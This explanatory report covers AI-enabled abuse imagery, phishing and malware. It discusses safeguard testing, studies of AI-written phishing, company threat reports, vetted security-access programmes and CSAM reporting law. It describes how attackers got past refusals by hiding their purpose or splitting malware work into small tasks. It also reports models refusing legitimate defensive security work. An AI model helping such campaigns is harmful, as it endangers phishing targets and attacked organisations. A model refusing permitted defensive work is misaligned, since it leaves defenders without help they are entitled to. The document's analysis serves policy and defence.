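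Results for separate parts are also hard to combine. Suppose a provider's model refuses 99% of forbidden requests and its output filter catches 95% of forbidden pictures. If the errors are independent, the whole system fails on 0.05% of forbidden requests. If the forbidden requests that the model accepts also tend to produce pictures that the filter misses, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, 20 times as high. Distinguishing between these cases requires a test of the whole system, which might produce illegal images.

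An organisation that can lawfully hold child abuse images could help test a provider's output filter by running it on those images and returning only the scores. The images would have to include recent AI-generated ones, because a filter that recognises old photographs may do worse on them.

Sampling posted images avoids asking for anything illegal, and it revealed most of what the public knows about Grok. But a researcher may still download an illegal image by accident, and the platform controls access. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch states that X blocked its work on such images. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from the platform. A court dismissed that suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. The prospect of legal bills may deter other research groups from similar studies.

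### Should testing be compulsory?

British child-safety groups welcomed the testing defence, but some wanted testing to be mandatory. "To make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional," Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC told the BBC. She wants the government to require AI developers to use the new provision, so that protection against abuse becomes part of product design. Kerry Smith, who runs the IWF, said the announcement could be a "vital step" towards making products safe before release.

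Their case rests partly on which companies would volunteer for testing. Companies that already take child safety seriously will apply for permission, pay for the tests and fix the problems they find, but a company that left its chatbot out of three annual risk reports may not. Voluntary testing could therefore produce the most information about the systems that least need testing. Requiring every company to test would also remove the commercial advantage of launching before testing.

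One objection to compulsory tests is that they would create more of the material the law is trying to eliminate. If 50 companies each made 3,000 attempts on systems that failed once in 100, they would produce about 1,500 images. People might have to look at them, and a leak could do serious harm. Testers could reduce these risks by scoring images automatically, deleting them at once and stopping as soon as a system had clearly failed. They could also avoid using any real child's likeness, but then nobody would measure how the system handles a classmate's photograph, one of the most likely forms of abuse.

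The burden of testing is a better reason to limit the duty than to reject it. If ministers authorise only a few testers, a small developer could wait months for an appointment. A model that cannot produce realistic people hardly needs the full test. For other models, a provider could use the lawful substitutes first and reserve direct testing for systems that pass them.

Passing a test could also create false confidence, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it afterwards, and a provider can add a feature that changes what users can do. Grok was already on the market when X introduced the editing feature, so a single test before the original release would have come too early. A useful testing duty would apply again whenever a provider makes a major change to the model or to what users can do with it.

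It would also have to require the company to act on the result. Testers could have found the main problem with Grok's feature in an afternoon, using photographs of consenting adults and without making any illegal images. The company had already seen what the feature could do from a bikini picture of Musk.

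## How well do safeguards hold against phishing and malware?

The best-protected AI models refuse most explicit requests for phishing or malware, but attackers can often get help by hiding their purpose. AI-written phishing also works. In a 2026 experiment at a German university, one in ten employees clicked a link in an email that AI had tailored to them. Stricter filters would hinder people who defend computer systems, because they need much of the same help as attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore give wider access to security professionals they have vetted.

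### Experiments on people

Researchers test phishing emails by sending them with harmless links and counting how many recipients click. People who expect a fake email look out for it, so researchers often hide part of the study's purpose and explain it afterwards.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks, but a university ethics board had reviewed the plan, and they told everyone the truth at the end. They divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25:

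| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until email services accepted it | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Individual emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent | 54% |
| The same, with a person able to correct the AI's work | 56% |

The AI tool's emails clearly drew more clicks than ordinary spam. The study is too small to show that the tool equalled the experts, because with 25 people a click rate of 54% is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single invitation for students and researchers in all fields, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient.

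The difference in time and cost is more certain. Researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did it for about four cents. Most models refused when the researchers asked outright for a phishing email, but the refusals were easy to get round, and no model refused to research the targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, so its later date is not evidence that the experiment was repeated.

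In 2025, Reuters tested chatbots with older people. According to MediaPost, Reuters reporters used the chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the chatbots also helped plan the simulated campaign, for example by suggesting the best time of day to send the emails.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test of phishing emails on 108 unpaid volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. The volunteers had consented to a study of behaviour and email, and an ethics board approved the study. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the click rate per email was about 4.5%.

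The test had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether emails by human criminals would have done better or worse. Emails from Meta's chatbot drew eight of the 12 clicks, but the test used only nine emails from five chatbots, so the emails' subjects may explain the difference. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

In a separate test, Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests to each of six models. Some were openly malicious, while others hid their purpose or tried to get round the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one kind. There were only ten requests of each kind. One kind never mentioned a crime, so a model that complied may have treated it as a request for an ordinary message.

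In the much larger university experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig as part of the university's phishing training. The university's administration and staff committee had approved the training. Staff received a briefing a week before the first emails and an explanation after the last.

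| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because for that group they divided by all emails sent, including those that never arrived.

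AI made little difference to generic emails. Its advantage was personalising thousands of emails for about three cents each. The human author, a senior security researcher, did more than twice as well as the AI but spent seven minutes on each person. At that pace, writing to all 3,310 people in the AI group would have taken about 386 hours.

Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the emails also differed in topic. The generic emails were about a password and a staff survey, while most of the personalised ones offered things like conference invitations and research collaborations. Having more information about a person did not lead to more clicks, as the third of staff with the longest AI-written profiles clicked significantly less often than the others.

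The first study's participants had signed up to receive emails, while the university staff in this one had just been warned about phishing, so the fall from 54% to 10% does not mean that AI phishing has become less effective. The university set its spam filter to let the test emails through, so the experiment measured people's caution without the filter's usual protection.

Volunteers in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. But the reported samples may be easier to spot than phishing in general, because somebody had already recognised them. The volunteers also rated the emails instead of receiving them as real messages. The other studies measured clicks, but a click is only the first step towards losing money or a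 password.

### Misuse in the field

Threat reports by AI companies describe what real attackers do with the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes a case from Iran in which an attacker used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people there. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker broke the work into smaller tasks.

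Anthropic does not explain how it discovered this attacker. It banned the accounts, used its findings to improve its safeguards, and shared those findings with other companies and public bodies. The attacker had used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run the attacks, so the ban could not disable tools that were already finished.

In another case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI throughout its operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. AI agents set up phishing sites, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. They also rebuilt the group's malware when security products detected it. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case, but says it stopped the activity and strengthened its safeguards.

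In a third case, criminals stole companies' data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic suspects they belonged to a group called ShinyHunters. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The criminals also stole one victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the criminals and contacted victims and the authorities.

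In May 2026, Google reported the first attacker it had found using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Such exploits attack a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented that. Six months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs.

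OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and free of errors. OpenAI also banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing.

### What the companies cannot see

These reports show that safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often. A company can describe only the misuse it has detected, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If a company bans more accounts next year, misuse may have increased or detection may have improved.

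Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. But GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) explains that the 832 were only the banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to assess. People who used Claude to write one convincing email probably left less to study than people who spent weeks building malware with it.

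Stolen keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests appear to come from an honest customer. In another of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign, mixing their own requests with those of the keys' owners. The activist got into the systems of at least 14 organisations.

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic called its safety measures "generally effective". Outsiders cannot check this claim without a failure rate. Anthropic cannot count the malicious requests it missed, but it could estimate their number by having people review a random sample of the traffic its filters let through.

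Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strictest cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have stopped attackers, but attackers may instead have chosen less protected models, or the misuse may have gone undetected.

### Why defenders need the same help

Phishing emails use the same language as honest ones, so a model that refused to write any email asking someone to click a link and log in would be useless to most offices.

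Legitimate and harmful uses overlap just as much in technical work. A company with hundreds of known flaws has to decide which to repair first, and working exploits show which ones an outsider could use. Running an exploit again after the repair shows whether the flaw is fixed. A hospital that finds ransomware on its computers needs to know what the program does, but the same explanation could help a criminal improve the ransomware.

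Tests of new models show how hard it is to help defenders without also helping attackers. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was stricter about refusing malicious coding requests but also refused more legitimate ones. A security team can therefore expect more refusals, but it can't tell from this result how much of its work the model will refuse.

*Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's description of its programme for security professionals, says that anyone can use the company's generally available models to review code, repair known flaws, look for flaws in their own code and sort through security alerts. But the company's filters may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works. Campbell and colleagues found that models from 2024 often refused malware analysis too, so the problem persists in newer models.

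SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI's standard filters block most cybersecurity prompts. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, which lists secure code review, threat modelling and general defence among the uses of its standard models. Neither source gives a refusal rate.

AI can also protect people who receive phishing emails. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. The detection rate is impressive, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

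### Access for verified professionals

Although a model cannot identify who is making a request, a company can vet some users beforehand. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI and Anthropic both now have programmes with several levels of access.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
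|---|---|---|
| Levels | Blue, for defensive work; Red, for penetration testing and developing exploits | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access |
| Open to individuals | Blue only | Defense only |
| What individuals need | Identity check, paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key | Identity check, paid plan, description of their work and a statement about their security controls |
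| Work for customers | Only on systems the user has permission to test; no access for customers | Separate approval for each service; products that customers use are not yet eligible |

To verify identity, OpenAI checks a government identity document and signals such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update. Approval doesn't remove every filter. Users still have to switch Daybreak on for the work in question and follow OpenAI's usage policy. Even then, Blue users get the standard safeguards on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

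Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. It generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. For Specialized Access, it works with the US government to review every organisation in depth.

These programmes began with few participants. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI has since approved 2,000 organisations for Daybreak. OpenAI says that after attacks on American water systems, local teams used its models to find and repair flaws without interrupting the water supply.

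The restrictions mostly burden people who are left out of the approval schemes. The bank's security tester from the earlier examples can ask for a working exploit if they belong to an organisation approved for the right level, but a self-employed tester with the same client and the same written permission cannot apply for that level at either company. A small firm that tests other companies' systems with Claude needs two approvals from Anthropic, one for its own work and one for the service it sells.

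Some applicants can do nothing to qualify. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic considers whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are sensible, but they mean a hospital may have weaker tools because of the country it is in. The criminals attacking it face no eligibility check if they run an open-weight model themselves.

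Applicants also have little protection against mistakes. If OpenAI finds someone ineligible, its support staff cannot explain the checks behind the result or override it. OpenAI admits that it removed some individuals' access while correcting its own technical error, then asked them to verify themselves again without promising to restore their access. Someone who loses access during an attack may not have time to reapply. The companies could reduce this harm by explaining refusals and letting people appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

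Verification is also weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. One of the criminals in Anthropic's ShinyHunters case claimed to have collected lawful rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. An applicant with that record might look ideal. Verification still makes misuse riskier for the user, because the AI company knows who they are and can watch what they do.

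Verifying users works only if the verified person is the one using the account, which is why OpenAI requires a physical key. Anthropic has given organisations with Defense Access until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, the type of credential that attackers stole in several of its cases. Until then, their API keys expire every seven days.

### Do safeguards help if attackers can go elsewhere?

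Critics of strict safeguards can argue that a refusal only sends the attacker to another tool, and they have strong evidence in the case of phishing. Czybik and colleagues wrote their personalised emails with open-weight models on their own computers, where no company could refuse a request or close an account. The smaller open models often wrote badly structured emails until the researchers trained them on invented examples from GPT-4o, a commercial model. A stricter GPT-4o might have slowed the work but probably would not have stopped it.

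Real attackers also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that they may use different models at different stages and usually combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic found a service for biology researchers that automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also says that none of the hacking operations it described depended on an entirely new technique, and that several relied on attack software anyone can download.

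Some attackers work hard to reach the best commercial models, which defenders of safeguards can cite as evidence that free models are less useful to them. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. But attackers also have other reasons to want stolen access, since it lets them work at someone else's expense and under someone else's name.

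How much a refusal helps depends on what else the attacker could use. Suppose a criminal could send 1,000 convincing emails a day with a commercial model and 900 with an open one. Refusing would prevent at most 100 emails a day. But if only the commercial model could find a certain flaw in a hospital's software, refusing might prevent the whole attack.

Early access to a capable model can help defenders against software flaws, even if the advantage is temporary. If open models can find the same flaws six months later, defenders have had six months to repair them. A delay has no similar benefit against phishing, because it does not make people much better at recognising a false email.

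Attackers who use commercial services also leave evidence that investigators can find. Anthropic discovered several operations while attackers were still preparing them and could warn others, which it could not have done if the attackers had run a model on their own computers. Bans may not last, however. The operator of the biology service returned within days. If safeguards drive the most careful attackers to private models, the companies will learn less about them.

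This evidence doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevent overall. The experiments on people used emails that models had already agreed to write, and the threat reports don't compare their findings with what would have happened without safeguards. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by giving similar groups of volunteers the same harmless practice target and comparing the results of those using a filtered commercial model, an open-weight model or no AI.

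For now, the case for strict safeguards is strongest for the most capable models and for work such as finding new software flaws, and weakest for ordinary phishing emails. Refusing openly criminal requests has almost no effect on honest users, so companies have good reason to keep doing it. But blocking every email that might be phishing would greatly hinder those users and barely inconvenience criminals.

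Protection against phishing at the receiving end does not depend on which model wrote the email. Heiding and Lermen recommend digital proof of who sent a message. BIFOLD, the research institute where two of the university study's researchers work, advises organisations to assume that some accounts will fall to personalised phishing and to limit the damage. The freight company from the earlier examples could require a second employee to confirm any change to the account that receives its payments. The stranger might still get a password, but could not redirect the money with that alone.

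## What happens after a violation is detected?

When a filter flags a request, the company usually blocks the output and may warn the user or close the account. If the material appears to be child sexual abuse material, American law requires online services to report it. Phishing and malware rarely trigger such a duty. In 2025, the American clearing house for child abuse reports received 1.5 million reports linked to AI, but most came from Amazon's checks of its training data and contained nothing police could act on.

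### From alert to appeal

Suppose a man uploads a photograph to an online AI agent and asks for an altered version. The photograph matches a fingerprint on the list of known CSAM kept by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house. The case might then go through these steps:

1. The service blocks the request before the agent makes a picture.
2. An employee opens the photograph to confirm the match, or the company relies on the software alone.
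3. The company sends NCMEC a report.
4. It preserves the photograph and related records, which for an agent could include the log of its tool calls.
5. It suspends or closes the man's account.
6. NCMEC makes the report available to police, who decide whether to investigate.
7. The man can appeal to the company. If he succeeds he may get his account back, but police may already have the report.

Whether a company's employee views a file before the company reports it can affect a later prosecution. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported without any employee viewing them. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Miller* (2020).

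A fake login page requires more judgement, because nobody keeps a list that settles whether it is criminal. A reviewer might look at the account's other requests before deciding on a warning or a ban. If the agent has already published the page, closing the account does not take it down, so somebody also has to contact the web host.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. In the previous half-year, it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about one in thirty. The company may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

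These figures do not give an error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic also doesn't break the bans down by reason. The total includes bans for breaking its rules on supported countries, so many may be unrelated to unlawful content.

### The American duty to report

The duty in 18 U.S.C. 2258A applies to companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services. That probably includes a company that runs a chatbot or agent online for its customers, but not a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

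Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that obtains "actual knowledge" of facts pointing to an apparent violation of certain laws must report those facts to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". These laws cover most federal child pornography offences, sex trafficking of minors, and enticement, which means persuading a minor to take part in illegal sexual activity. If the company only sees signs that a child pornography offence may be planned or imminent, reporting is optional.

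The company must give its own contact details and report the facts, but it can comply with a report that nobody can use, because almost everything that would help police is optional. The optional details include the user's name, email address, internet address and location, the time of the upload, and the image itself.

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, added trafficking and enticement to what companies must report. It also extended the time that companies must preserve a report's contents from 90 days to one year, and allowed them to keep the material longer to combat child exploitation. They must store it securely and limit which employees can see it.

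The same act raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. The maximums for later failures are $1 million and $850,000 respectively. The fines apply only to companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report.

Section 2258A does not require companies to monitor users or search for CSAM, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government ordered companies to search, courts could treat them as its agents, and the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for government searches. But a company that never searches will rarely learn of anything it has to report.

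### Prompts, text and generated images

Congress wrote the reporting duty around listed crimes, so its application to AI output depends on the definitions of those crimes.

| What the company finds | Does it have to report? |
|---|---|
| A known abuse photograph that a user uploaded | Yes |
| A sexual image altered to show an identifiable child | Yes |
| A photorealistic sexual image of an invented child | Probably |
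| An obscene cartoon of an invented child | Probably not |
| A sexual story about an invented child | No |
| Messages written to lure a real child into sex | Yes, if they point to enticement |
| A request for CSAM that the model refused | Unclear, but the company may report it if it suggests a planned crime |

The company probably has to report the photorealistic image, because the reporting duty covers apparent violations. The user might later have a defence if no actual child was involved, but the company usually cannot tell whether the child is real.

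The cartoon could still be illegal under section 1466A, the obscenity statute at issue in *Anderegg*. An earlier version of the reporting duty, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, named that section, but the current list of reportable crimes omits it. A company can therefore have no duty to report an image it finds, even if sending that image is a crime.

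It is hard to decide whether to report a refused request, because federal law also punishes attempts to commit many child pornography offences. A detailed request with a classmate's photograph attached looks much more like an attempt than one ambiguous sentence does. OpenAI avoids much of this uncertainty by reporting requests for CSAM as well as uploads, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

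### What the AI totals count

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows that the last figure mixes very different discoveries:

| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data | About 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | More than 12,000 |
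| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chats | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | More than 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. This total appears to be the sum of the three categories about users' images and files. Only about 7,000 of those reports (4%) are in the category for generated material, and the rest involve files that users supplied. The reports are serious because many of those files may show the abuse of real children, but they do not show how often an AI system produced what the user wanted.

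Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form for reporting to NCMEC had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for training data, uploads and requests as well as for generated images. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked as AI-related in the first half of 2025, and press coverage took them to mean a large number of generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of these reports and later said that none concerned AI-generated material.

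The totals can also miss AI-generated images. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000. A social network may report a generated picture without realising that AI made it, so the report may never be counted in the AI total.

Providers' own figures also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI says the total includes supplements to earlier reports and that it may report the same user or file more than once. More users or better detection could also have raised the total.

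Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that detects new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers. These categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. OpenAI's total is about eight times as large, but the companies have different products and numbers of users, so the totals do not measure how dangerous their models are.

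### When the agent is part of another company's product

Suppose an employee uploads a known child abuse image to the software firm's office agent, which runs on Claude. If the firm gets Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic can detect the image. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* says Anthropic then sends NCMEC information about the input and the related account, and notifies the user or organisation.

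That account may belong to the software firm, so the report could lead police to the firm first, and they would need the firm's logs to identify the employee.

Once the firm learns from the notice what the employee uploaded, it has actual knowledge, and it probably has to file its own report if it counts as a provider under section 2258A. Anthropic can't simply forward the image to help, because the law lets a company that has made a report share the report's contents only with NCMEC, with police and in response to legal process. The firm may therefore learn nothing until investigators contact it.

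If the firm uses Claude through another company's cloud service, the alert may go elsewhere. Anthropic says its matching runs on its own services and its partners maintain their own screening. Before deploying an agent, a customer should ask which company scans uploads, because each company could assume that the other does.

Telling the account holder about a report lets an innocent user point out a mistake quickly, but it can warn an offender, who may then destroy evidence before police arrive.

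### Voluntary detection in the European Union

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of emails and messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them for CSAM. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1881* restored it until 3 April 2028. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) records that the new rules appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 July 2026.

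The exemption covers "number-independent interpersonal communications services", such as webmail and messaging apps. It does not cover audio communications or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets these conditions, among others:

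- Software may scan text only for patterns that suggest abuse, and must not be able to deduce what the messages say.
- A person must confirm newly discovered CSAM or suspected grooming before the company reports it.
- The company must report every verified suspicion without delay.
- Users must have a way to complain, and can go to court.
- The company may store the data for no more than 12 months after identifying the suspected abuse.

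Scanning is voluntary, but a company that scans under the exemption has to report what it confirms. The European limit and the American preservation period are both a year, but the American period starts when the company files its report. A company subject to both sets of rules could therefore reach the European limit before the American period ends.

A conversation between one person and a chatbot is probably outside these rules, because it is not a message between people. The EU's general data protection law still applies. If an agent emails a picture, the email service can scan the message under the exemption, unless the message is end-to-end encrypted.

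### Phishing and malware

If a provider catches someone building a copy of a freight company's login page, it can warn the company, the web host or the police, but no general US or EU law requires it to. Anthropic says it shared findings from its threat investigations with other companies and public bodies, but it could choose which cases to share and how much to disclose.

Some larger incidents are exceptions and must be reported. Many laws require notice after a data breach, though the duty usually falls on the organisation that lost the data. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a single blocked phishing page is unlikely to qualify.

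American privacy law also generally restricts online services from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions that include emergencies and reports to NCMEC. A company that wants to send police a suspected criminal's private conversation about malware may need a different exception or a court order.

A provider could be required to warn a company once one of the provider's employees confirms that someone is preparing to attack it. The warning would take little effort and might prevent a theft that closing one account would not. This would be more useful than a duty to report every suspected phishing email, which would be a mistake because filters cannot reliably distinguish fraud from training exercises and legitimate business email.

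### What a false report costs

In 2022, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father she identified only as Mark. A nurse had asked for photographs of his toddler's infection before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Google closed Mark's account and reported him. Police obtained a warrant for his Google data, investigated, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account. He lost his email, his photographs and his phone number, which was also through Google.

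The photographs were new, so they could not have been on any list of known images. Human review helps in such cases, but a reviewer who sees a picture without the conversation with the nurse may make the same mistake as the software. An appeal lets the user supply the missing facts, if the company is willing to consider them.

Someone in Mark's position would have difficulty suing. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* broadly protects companies from civil claims and criminal charges over their reports, except in cases of misconduct. Without that protection, a company might hesitate to report a real case for fear of a lawsuit. But the protection applies to reporting and preserving evidence, and is not a good reason to keep an account closed after police have cleared its owner.

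### Reports police cannot use

Amazon scanned training data, some of it from the public web. It removed suspected CSAM before training and reported it to NCMEC, but child-safety officials received no information about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Police could not use the reports to find a victim, an offender or the website that hosted the image.

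Pfefferkorn adds that the reports contained neither the suspected file nor its fingerprint. Amazon had also deliberately set its matching to accept loose matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told her in January 2026 that it had learned of this problem only the week before.

Spending just one minute on each of the 1.1 million reports would take an analyst more than 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The actual time was probably lower because NCMEC can process some reports automatically. But as The Washington Times (2026) notes, false positives make investigators waste resources on bogus leads. This leaves them less time to help children in danger.

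Amazon defended its caution in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*), saying that it scans training data to protect customers and that such safeguards cannot provide the same detail as tools that consumers use. This limit explains why the reports named no user, but not why Amazon did not tell NCMEC from the start that it had found the material in training data and expected many false matches.

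Other companies had the same problem as Amazon. More than 10% of all industry reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had occurred. xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI were among the companies where more than half of reports lacked this information.

The law encourages this behaviour, because it punishes a company for knowingly failing to report but not for sending useless reports. Congress could require reports to include a few facts that companies usually have, such as where they found the file, whether an employee viewed it, and how AI was involved. Public pressure has already helped. After a Senate inquiry in April 2026 into eight companies, including Amazon and xAI, NCMEC said all of them had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

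### Is the scanning justified?

Privacy campaigners object to searching everyone's messages to find a few offenders. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, said in November 2025 that a proposal to make voluntary scanning permanent would legitimise "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2025). EU lawmakers accept part of this argument, acknowledging in the preamble to their temporary rules that voluntary detection interferes with the privacy of all users, including those who have done nothing wrong.

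Supporters of scanning reply that not scanning also harms children. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, calls the months after the old exemption expired an "unprecedented online blind spot" in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*. Reports from companies can help police identify and rescue children who are still being abused, and few of those children can report the crime themselves.

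In July 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject the Council's version of the rules, according to the Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026). The rejection failed because it required an absolute majority of all members at that stage. Members then added the exclusion for encrypted messages, which the Council accepted.

Much of the disagreement is about what scanning should look for. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* reports that Birgit Sippel, who led Parliament's work on the extension, wanted to limit scanning to known images and material that people had flagged. Matching known images has the best justification, because it reveals little about messages that do not match. Classifiers for new images can find children whose abuse nobody has discovered, but they would also examine family photographs like Mark's. The final rules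 allow both methods, as well as searches for grooming.

Better evidence should soon be available. Companies that use the exemption must publish their numbers of false positives and user complaints by the end of January 2027. EU countries must later publish how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted.

Privacy is another reason AI services should require stronger evidence to report a user than to block a request. A service can refuse to make a picture without disclosing who requested it, but a report gives police the user's identity and perhaps their conversation. An employee should therefore review a new image and its context before the company reports the user.
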